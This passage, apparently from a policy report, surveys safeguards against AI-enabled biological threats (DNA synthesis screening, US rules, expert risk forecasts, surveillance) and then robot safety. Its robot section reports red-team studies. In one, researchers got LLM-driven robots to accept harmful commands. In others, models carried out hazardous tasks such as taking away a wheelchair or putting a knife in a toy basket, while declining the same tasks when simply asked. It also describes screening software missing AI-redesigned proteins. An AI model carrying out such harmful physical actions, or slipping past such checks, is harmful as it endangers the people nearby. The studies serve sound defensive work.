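Equipment is harder to control because legitimate laboratories need much the same machines and supplies as an attacker would. A rule strict enough to keep this equipment from every possible attacker would also keep it from hospitals, universities and drug companies.

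Controlling access to samples helps stop people from stealing or buying an existing pathogen. But in 2002, scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a virus could be produced without a sample. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies then took the first steps to prevent misuse of the technology, and by the mid-2000s they had software for checking orders.

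### How synthesis screening works

Companies make DNA and RNA to order, and researchers use it every day to develop medicines and study disease. A company that screens its orders usually works through four steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any worrying resemblance.
2. The company checks the customer, including the institution they work for and what they intend to do with the material.
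3. A person reviews the flagged order. Screening software produces many false alarms, so this step keeps legitimate research moving as well as stopping dangerous orders.
4. The company fills the order, delays it while asking for more information, or refuses it. It may also report its suspicions to the authorities.

The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming in a private individual's order. Using both checks also helps because the software can flag a dangerous sequence even if the customer lies, and the customer check can flag a suspicious buyer even if the sequence is missing from the database.

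Screening DNA orders costs money and takes time. Stewart, in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, writes that false alarms make human review of flagged orders expensive. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies sometimes turn away revenue, and that a competitor that skips the checks may win the order. Many companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check both orders and customers, but membership is voluntary.

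The protection screening gives depends on what share of companies screen and how well their software works. By 2030, the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, they would stop about 72% of dangerous orders placed with companies chosen at random.

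An attacker who knew which companies were careless would order from one of them. Sentinel Bio's plan therefore includes what it calls strategic ambiguity, meaning that public information should not reveal which providers might let an order through. This makes outside scrutiny harder, because a published ranking would put pressure on the worst companies but also identify them to attackers.

### Who has to screen?

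Screening began as a voluntary practice and is now partly compulsory in the United States. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main provisions. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must:

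- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless verified screening software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

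A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. NIST will test suppliers and software by trying to find their weaknesses, whereas the 2024 framework let companies vouch for themselves. The rules take full effect in October 2027, so in late 2026 they are mostly commitments that have yet to be carried out.

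Specialists have welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several of their comments from *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do a lot of work quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was concerned about the benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it.

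The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, because it is not a law.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The House has a separate bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in 2027. Major American synthesis companies support legislation that covers the whole market because it would stop competitors from gaining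 an advantage by skipping the checks.

AI executives support compulsory screening too. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports a June appeal for mandatory screening and record-keeping, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those who backed the demand that month. US senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House, quoting AI executives and researchers who saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. These executives know their models well, so their concern about those barriers deserves some weight. But as ChinaTalk notes, the cost of screening falls mainly on DNA companies rather than AI developers, so it is easy for AI companies to support.

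The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 asking providers to screen. The European Commission proposed binding rules in its Biotech Act of December 2025, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread screening abroad through commerce rather than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories.

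That incentive is weaker for suppliers with few American customers. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which argues that the US and China should include screening in their talks. A country can require its own laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen orders, but a pathogen made abroad can still spread there.

### Can screening recognise proteins that AI has redesigned?

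Even if every company screened its orders, the software would still have to recognise the harmful ones. Biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data, can propose new versions of a natural protein that have very different sequences but may keep its function. The Microsoft-led Paraphrase Project tested whether screening software would still recognise harmful proteins after AI had redesigned them in this way.

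*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes tests of whether existing screening tools flag AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. The team included screening software developers and employees of DNA suppliers. They tested four tools, according to Chan and colleagues. Not all of the tools could reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

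The developers then updated their software, after which the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep the original protein's function. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* compares the process to how software companies handle security flaws, where researchers report a weakness privately and the developers fix it before the details become widely known.

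The 97% figure is an average across tools, so the weakest tool may have done worse. It also leaves out variants that seemed less likely to work, which the team judged using computer predictions rather than laboratory tests. Some of the variants that the tools missed might therefore have been useless, and some of those left out might have worked. The result is good evidence that developers can repair a known weakness quickly, but it does not measure how likely screening is to fail against a real attacker.

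The repair is not a permanent solution, because the design tools keep improving. Chan and colleagues attribute several weaknesses of screening to its reliance on resemblance to known hazards. They recommend that software also try to predict what a sequence does, and that companies share information about suspicious activity that no single supplier would notice. Predicting function is harder than detecting resemblance, because biologists do not fully understand what many natural sequences do.

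Safeguards that all rely on resemblance to known threats could all fail for the same reason. The new American policy may increase this dependence, because NIST will maintain a single official list and method for deciding which sequences are of concern. A common standard should improve screening at the weakest suppliers, which probably matters more at present, but an omission from the list could affect every supplier. NIST's plan to test the software regularly is therefore important, and it depends on the funding that Endy was worried about.

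Screening also covers only one way of obtaining a pathogen. Gronvall told *Science* that biologists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch, and she called screening one measure among many.

### Surveillance, countermeasures and attribution

The remaining layers take effect mostly after a pathogen has been released. Disease surveillance comes first because the others depend on it. Hospitals, laboratories and public health agencies look for unusual illness, and an early warning gives them time to isolate patients and prepare treatment. According to Batalis, experts in 2024 considered American surveillance fragmented between agencies and jurisdictions, and wanted detection methods that don't require knowing in advance which pathogen to look for. Such methods would be particularly useful against an engineered pathogen that standard tests might miss.

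AI may help identify pathogens. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarizes a *Wired* report on Radical Numerics, a startup that claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

Medical countermeasures include vaccines, drugs and the hospital capacity to use them. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccine research and hospital preparedness, partly because they help in natural pandemics as well as deliberate ones. Countermeasures also depend less than screening does on how an attacker obtained the pathogen. But they can come too late, because a vaccine may not exist yet and a late warning from surveillance delays the rest of the response. Chan and colleagues note that scientists used AI models during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so progress in AI can strengthen this layer while weakening others.

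Surveillance and countermeasures don't prevent an attack, but they can greatly reduce the number of deaths. They belong together in an estimate as one layer of detection and response.

Attribution means working out where a pathogen came from and who was responsible. Its main value is deterrence, since people may be less willing to attempt an attack if they expect investigators to find them. Deterrence acts at the beginning of the pathway, although the investigation comes at the end, too late to help the first victims. It probably works better on governments, which have a great deal to lose, than on someone who does not care about being caught.

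To determine who is responsible for a biological attack, investigators need reference collections, scientific methods and trained staff, and they may need samples from other countries. Batalis suggests that governments should give stronger support to the United Nations Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged biological attacks. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory body, thinks the country has improved since the 2001 anthrax attacks but is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack.

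The commission also warns that AI can already design novel biological threats and might design some that current attribution methods could not trace. The first claim goes further than the published evidence on human disease. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which scientists had made and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI, although AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria. If an attacker ordered DNA, investigators might also be able to trace the buyer through the eight years of records that the new American policy requires, if the supplier kept them.

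## Which biological safeguards do the analyses rank highest?

Research groups disagree about which biological safeguards should come first. Some favour controls on AI models and DNA orders, while others put disease surveillance or protective equipment near the top. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the threats they considered and the criteria they used. Very few of them scored all the safeguards on a single list.

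### Choosing by feasibility and impact

The most systematic attempt comes from RAND. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, collected proposals from earlier reports, most of which had dealt with one measure or a few. They placed the proposals along the steps of making a biological weapon, then judged how feasible each one was and how much difference it would make. They chose seven strategies to develop further:

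- removing dangerous information from models, for instance by "unlearning", extra training that is meant to make a model lose particular knowledge
- filtering what people enter into biological design tools and what the tools produce
- building AI agents that work on biosecurity
- paying outsiders who find and report safety flaws
- enforcing the existing controls on materials and equipment
- improving disease surveillance and attribution
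- checking the records behind a DNA order before anyone makes the DNA

Dettman and colleagues were choosing what to develop, and they favoured measures that looked achievable. That may be why the list includes a check on an order's records but not ordinary sequence screening, which many companies already do. A place on the list therefore does not mean that a measure protects people well today.

Information removal accounts for five of the twelve individual measures within the seven strategies. Chan and colleagues are less confident about it, pointing out that a model can score worse on a test of hazardous knowledge while retaining some of that knowledge. They also consider filtering the training data insufficient by itself. If they are right, the largest group of measures on the RAND list is also one of the less dependable.

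### Controls on models and DNA orders

In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, narrows the choice to two "choke points": safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA and RNA synthesis.

The CSIS argument starts from the falling number of people needed to run a biological weapons programme. The American programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500. In the 1990s the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo had fewer than two dozen technical members and still completed many of the steps, although its biological attacks failed. CSIS expects AI to reduce the number again by supplying expertise that a group lacks. Model safeguards are meant to stop AI from supplying that expertise, and synthesis oversight is meant to stop a group from turning a design into physical material.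 CSIS also wants a cost-effective policy, which favours these two targeted measures over rebuilding public health.

CSIS acknowledges that neither choke point is secure. Few biological design tools have any safeguards, and users of an openly released tool can restore some of what its developers left out. The American list of regulated pathogens and toxins has 63 entries, or about 150 together with the items under export control, and screening against these lists would miss a new organism. CSIS judged that designing such an organism was well beyond the AI systems of the time.

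Its three recommendations follow from these weaknesses. First, Congress should fund NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which faced proposed budget cuts. Second, CAISI should test the leading design tools, including non-commercial ones. Third, the government should plan a standard screening system that uses AI to assess what a sequence does. The American policy of November 2026 partly addresses the third recommendation.

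Chan and colleagues rank access control as the most consequential layer of protection for biological AI models. Access can range from open release, through access for vetted researchers, to a service that runs only on the developer's computers. They rank it highest because the other protections, such as monitoring use, withdrawing access and screening outputs, work only while the developer still runs the model. Open release is therefore a common-cause failure that disables all of them.

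Access also matters more for design tools than for chatbots because developers cannot train most design tools to refuse requests as chatbots do. These tools work on biological sequences rather than ordinary language, so they have no representation of what the user intends.

Developers now often decide how accessible to make their tools without much thought. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Analysts assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysts found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how hard it was to get.

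Chan and colleagues rank access control only against other protections for AI models, such as monitoring and limits on agents. They discuss synthesis screening separately and call synthesis a critical control point too. They do not compare access control with vaccines or clean air, so their ranking cannot be used to decide whether a government should spend additional money on protecting models or on hospitals.

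### From prevention to recovery

Other groups recommend a combination of safeguards rather than one or two layers. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, RAND's August 2026 report sets out nine strategies with four aims: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds in AI's biological abilities "have not yet been crossed". A measure that stops an amateur may do nothing to stop a government laboratory, and Guerra wants layers that reinforce one another because the people who might misuse AI range from individuals to state-backed groups.

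RAND's report treats preparedness for an outbreak as a form of deterrence. This idea is central to the strategy in *Deterrence by Resilience*, which Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Belfer Center, a security research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School. Deterrence traditionally works by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack will fail, or by the threat of punishment afterwards. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both increasingly insufficient now that dangerous abilities are spreading beyond state programmes to many more people.

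Their alternative is to make an attacker doubt that an attack would succeed, spread widely or bring any strategic advantage. This overlaps with denial but extends much further along the pathway, from prevention through detection, attribution, readiness and response to recovery. If a country can spot an outbreak early, keep essential services going and produce treatments quickly, an attacker gains less, and fewer people die if an attack happens anyway.

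Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consulted researchers, officials and company leaders rather than scoring the options, and they ask readers to treat all their proposals as one system. Their many proposals include binding safety tests for advanced models, a federal office for biological data, and biosafety rules for every laboratory, even "cloud labs" that run experiments for remote customers. They also propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, which would release emergency money automatically. This would address a common reason surveillance fails, which is that governments stop paying for it between epidemics.

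The breadth makes it hard to tell what to do first if Congress will fund only part of it. The workshop described in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. RAND and Helena split 22 participants into small teams and asked them for ways to reduce risk in different parts of the chain, which, as one would expect, produced a diverse portfolio.

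The scenario can affect the ranking just as strongly. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises they ran for RAND with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus had escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build, a natural first choice when prevention has already failed. Those who discussed prevention disagreed about whether restricting AI models was more useful than focusing on particular threat actors.

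The think tank that named the two choke points gave different advice when one of its working groups looked at American biodefence more broadly in February 2026. The group's recommendations, which The Republic of Agora (2026) reposted, include reviewing medical countermeasures every year and putting the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in charge of combining surveillance data from across the federal government.

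### How much do experts expect safeguards to help?

Most of these analyses do not estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do so in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had worked in both, and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

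| Situation | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. Leading models would have to stay proprietary and resist attempts to bypass their refusals, and major economies would have to make DNA companies check both orders and customers. With all of these in place, the forecast falls by about two-thirds, which removes nearly nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI. If the yearly risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

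This supports the CSIS view that models and synthesis are good places to intervene. It doesn't show which of the two matters more, because the 0.4% is for both combined. The institute reports no equivalent forecast for surveillance, vaccines or clean air, so those measures could be better or worse. The forecast also stops applying if anyone can download a model with these abilities.

The panel also underestimated the pace of AI. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the panel's answers are taken literally, its forecast should therefore have been 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

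A later panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the virology test by then. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed this panel of 77 people about the laboratory trial of novices with and without AI. The panel was partly different from the earlier one, and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Experts may say that a test result would multiply the risk by five, but not raise their estimate that much when the result arrives.

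In the trial itself, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much from AI. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast that 40% of novices with AI and 30% of those without it would complete the core tasks. Only about 6% of participants did. Superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so the ranking could partly be luck, but it gives little reason to trust a virologist's forecast over a good generalist's.

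Parry and colleagues also found that respondents disagreed widely about the overall risk. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The range narrowed, but participants had also seen one another's forecasts and could have converged on a wrong answer.

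GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model based on historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by one person acting alone might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Because the model relies partly on expert opinion, its agreement with the surveys only weakly confirms their results.

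These forecasts can help readers judge whether a combination of safeguards is worth a serious effort. But a threefold difference between two scenarios is much less informative when respondents' estimates differ by a factor of two hundred.

### Early layers or late ones?

The main dispute is whether additional effort should go to safeguards early or late in the pathway. Early safeguards apply to data, models and DNA orders. Late ones include surveillance, clean air, protective equipment and vaccines, which work in much the same way whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

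Early safeguards can prevent infections entirely by stopping a pathogen from being made, while vaccines and respirators usually reduce harm only after people have begun to fall ill. Early safeguards can also be fairly cheap, because regulating a limited number of DNA suppliers costs less than equipping a whole population. Some are possible only for a limited time. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a government that delays buying respirators can still buy them next year. Stewart wants countries to make synthesis screening compulsory and to harmonise their rules, but thinks they are not on course to do this well enough before high-risk models become widespread.

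Supporters of late layers reply that prevention will sometimes fail. Foreign laboratories may follow different rules, a state can have its own synthesis equipment, and rules about AI don't prevent natural epidemics. An air cleaner doesn't need to recognise a customer or a DNA sequence, so it shares few weaknesses with screening and is therefore valuable even if it is only moderately effective.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines what equipment would protect the United States until medicines were ready in three severe outbreaks: one that spread very fast, one that spread unnoticed, and one in which the pathogen persisted in the environment. For the fast outbreak, it recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and providing air cleaning in essential workplaces equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour.

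To catch outbreaks that people had not noticed, they would add metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known pathogen. They suggest sampling wastewater at ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers every day. For the persistent pathogen, which is the hardest case, they propose sheltered zones with filtered air, but the designs still need prototypes and tests.

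Patel and colleagues conclude that such defences are plausible, and they call their work an initial framework. They assume that government acts quickly and most people comply, in order to separate the limits of the equipment from the limits of institutions. Their results are therefore close to the best that late layers could do, and a stockpile that nobody maintains or distributes would protect far fewer people.

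The ranking depends a good deal on what share of expected deaths comes from deliberate attacks. In an invented example, suppose an early safeguard would stop half of all attacks, and a late one would prevent a fifth of the deaths in every outbreak, whatever its source. If attacks account for a quarter of expected deaths, the early safeguard cuts the total by 12.5% and the late one by 20%. If attacks account for three-quarters, the early safeguard cuts the total by 37.5% and the late one still by 20%. The two are equal when attacks account for 40%. Two people could therefore agree about every safeguard's performance and still rank them differently. A real comparison would also include costs and the chance that a late safeguard works less well against an engineered pathogen.

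Which safeguard works best also depends on the attacker. CSIS was concerned with terrorism, where access to a model or a DNA supplier may be decisive. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also consider states, which depend less on commercial suppliers but have more reason to care whether an attack would bring an advantage. Deterrence by resilience, like attribution, should therefore work better against governments, which early controls are least able to stop, than against individuals. It cannot deter accidents, but the same preparations would still save lives after an accident or an attack by an individual.

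### Does restricting biological data slow medicine?

Unlike clean air, controls on data and design tools can hold back medical research. Researchers use the same data and tools to look for drugs and vaccines, and biology has a strong tradition of sharing them. If a laboratory has to apply for permission, or cannot get it, a useful treatment may arrive later. This harm is difficult to measure because nobody knows which discoveries would have been made without the controls.

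In her interview with Axios, Guerra favors tiered access, in which most data would remain open but only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most relevant to misuse. She would combine this with large public projects to produce new data for curing diseases, so that scientists gained resources as well as rules. She notes that drug companies already keep much of their data private, and her main concern is open data and tools from universities and research institutes.

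Anthropic already restricts one of its models in a similar way. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model because it thinks the same skills could help someone develop a weapon.

Tiered access reduces the burden on legitimate scientists but doesn't remove it. Someone has to decide who qualifies, and researchers at small or little-known institutions could find it harder to do so than those at famous ones. A new restriction also does little about data that people have already copied. The case for tiered access is most convincing if the restricted tier stays small. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would similarly tie access controls to the sensitivity of the data. They accept that regulation has compliance costs, which they would offset with tax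 credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from liability.

### Where the analyses agree

Most of the analyses recommend both early and late layers. For example, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the commission's sixteenth technology priority and called for investment in both.

| Analysis | Measures before a release | Measures after a release |
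|---|---|---|
| Dettman and colleagues | Information removal, filters on design tools, controls on materials, checks before synthesis | Surveillance and attribution |
| CSIS | Tests of design tools, better synthesis screening | None among its three recommendations |
| Chan and colleagues | Access control, synthesis screening | AI-assisted surveillance |
| RAND's nine strategies, as Axios reports them | Limits on access to information and materials, detection of misuse | Public health preparedness |
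| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | Rules for models and data, compulsory screening | Monitoring, attribution, response and recovery |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Model evaluation and safeguards | Surveillance, countermeasures and attribution |

All six analyses include controls on AI or on the information it provides, and five include a safeguard that works after a release. CSIS, the Belfer group, and Chan and colleagues want synthesis screening to consider what a sequence does as well as whether it resembles a listed threat. For the same reason, the Belfer group and Patel and colleagues want surveillance to detect pathogens that nobody has thought to look for. CSIS and the Belfer group would give CAISI a leading part in testing AI systems, which Congress would have to fund.

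The analyses therefore disagree mostly about how much weight to give prevention and resilience. CSIS, which has the shortest list, says that no single intervention is enough. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put resilience in their title, but the first six of their main recommendations are about prevention.

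## What stops an AI-driven robot from hurting people?

Most biological safeguards have weeks or months to work, but a robot arm can injure someone within seconds of receiving a bad instruction. Designers have long experience of building in protection beforehand, because factories used robots for decades before anyone connected one to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

A person can instruct newer robots in ordinary words. A language model turns the instruction into a plan or a next movement, and a motion controller turns that into motor commands. Safeguards can act at every stage.

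| Layer | What it does | Does it consider the purpose of a movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the language model | Declines a harmful instruction | Yes |
| Separate check on the plan | Compares the planned actions with safety rules | Yes |
| Motion controller | Rejects or trims movements outside the machine's operating range | No |
| Limits on speed and force | Make a collision less harmful | No |
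| Separation from people | Keeps people out of reach, or stops the robot when they come close | No |
| Emergency stop | Lets a person halt the machine | Only if that person does |
| The machine's own limits | Cap its strength, reach and running time | No |

The lower layers control how a robot moves, regardless of why it moves. An arm that slowly and gently puts a sharp knife in a toy basket stays within every speed and force limit, but a child who later reaches into the basket could be injured.

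### Limits built into the machine

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. It includes a sensor that stops a robot's arm when someone opens the gate in the surrounding fence, because that protection is lost if the sensor, the wiring or the controller fails. The steel fence itself works with the power off, so it is not part of functional safety. Designers first assess the risks, then decide which dangerous movement the safety function must prevent and how reliable it has to be. They build the function to detect its own faults and bring the machine to a safe state, much like a safety instrumented system in a chemical plant.

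The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2025) replaced the 2011 version of part 1, which covers the robot itself, in February 2025. Part 2 covers the installation around it. The safety functions in part 1 include:

- an emergency stop, which a person presses
- a protective stop, which a safeguard such as the gate sensor triggers
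- monitoring of the robot's speed, and limits on how far it can move
- speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a moving robot at a safe distance from people
- power and force limiting, for robots that may touch people

The safe distance between a person and a robot depends on how fast both move. If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second and the robot takes half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot must therefore start braking while the gap is still at least 0.8 metres plus the distance its arm travels before stopping. A slow sensor makes the necessary gap larger.

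The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that robots in one of its two classes can exert. It also avoids the popular term "collaborative robot", because the safety of working beside a robot depends on the whole application, including whether the robot is holding something dangerous, such as a blade. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years, a long time compared with the pace of AI development.

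ISO 10218 covers robots in workplaces that are closed to the public and where the operators are working adults. It does not cover military, police or healthcare robots, consumer products, or service robots in places open to the public. A household robot that takes spoken orders therefore falls outside the best-developed standard, although its makers can borrow the standard's principles.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to work inside a protected enclosure, to be able to detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or in some cases to do both. A remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see what it is doing. The machine must not run when this supervisory function is off.

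The regulation also requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving orders. A remote-controlled machine must respond only to its own control units. It must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a safety-related part develops a fault, or an expected signal fails to arrive.

According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves the main technical duties for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write these duties into the machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery rules may therefore operate for about eighteen months without them. EUROGIP's *Machinery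 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a guide from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, notes that the general safety requirements still apply in the meantime.

It is less clear whether these additions will cover a language model that just plans a robot's chores. The amending law's description of a "safety function" excludes AI intended only for assistance, convenience or automation. But its definition of a safety component also covers any part whose failure endangers people, which might include the planner.

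### Do language models refuse to cause harm?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is the first safeguard in a robot controlled by such a model. In 2024, researchers got three of these robots to accept harmful commands, according to *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers at universities in Britain and the United States also tested popular models with instructions involving injury, abuse or crime in everyday settings such as a kitchen or an older person's home. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved an order to take away a wheelchair, crutch or cane from the person using it. People who rely on these aids compared this to breaking their leg.

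One failure was enough to count a model as failing, and some answers only called an action "feasible", which is different from carrying it out. Still, a safeguard that lets through an obviously cruel command is weak. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), the researchers conclude that a language model should not be the only system controlling a physical robot. They call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

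More recent experiments put newer models in charge of real robot arms. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of a low-cost arm and tested it five times on each of three hazardous household instructions, including putting the knife in the toy basket and putting vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl. At each step, the model received camera images and the arm's position, then chose one movement towards the user's goal. It could also give up, but was told to do so only if it could not achieve the goal.

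Astra attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other 11 failed because it had trouble handling the objects, and the model never gave the hazard as its reason for stopping. But when Grover showed the same model the opening images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times. It agreed to all 15 harmless instructions he used as a comparison.

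The model could recognise the hazard, but nothing in the control loop prompted it to decide whether to proceed. Harm came up in only three of the 464 calls to the model during the trials, and each time the model went back to planning movements. Grover proposes asking the model, before the first movement, whether to proceed. He tested this with one model and one arm, on recorded images rather than in a running robot, and the question itself invites the model to judge safety. A check made only at the start would also miss hazards that appear during the task.

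The 11 failures resemble those of the biology novices who could not keep cells alive. Clumsiness protected people by accident, and nobody can rely on it lasting. In *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), Astra scored 33 percentage points higher on manipulation tasks than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5.

Leet and colleagues also gave six models four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models, including Astra, usually refused to stab a baby doll. The other three instructions involved fire or electrical hazards, and no model refused any of them more than 5% of the time. Perhaps the models recognise violence against something human-shaped more readily than ordinary household dangers.

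Even the result for the doll varies between tests. Grover cites an earlier benchmark, RoboHarm, in which Astra carried out the stabbing in 17 of 20 attempts and refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions overall. Leet and colleagues took their four tasks from RoboHarm and used the same model, but it mostly refused. They do not explain the difference. A refusal rate measured in one set-up is therefore a poor estimate of the probability of failure on demand in another.

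Grover's tests and those of Leet and colleagues both used motion limits, which protect mainly against movements that are too fast or too large. Leet and colleagues cite an evaluation of Astra that ended after its unsafe movements damaged the hardware. Motion limits are therefore necessary, but they do not check whether a tablet belongs in the bowl.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues designed RoboGuard, a separate check that examines what a robot is about to do. It has to apply general rules such as "do not harm anyone", which mean different things in different rooms.

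A designer first gives RoboGuard some general safety rules and a description of the actions the robot can take. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The system then works in four steps:

1. The robot's sensors update a map, which lists the objects around it, the places it can go and the connections between them.
2. A language model reads the rules and the map, but not the user's instruction. It reasons through the rules one at a time and works out what each requires in that place.
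3. The model writes the results as constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true.
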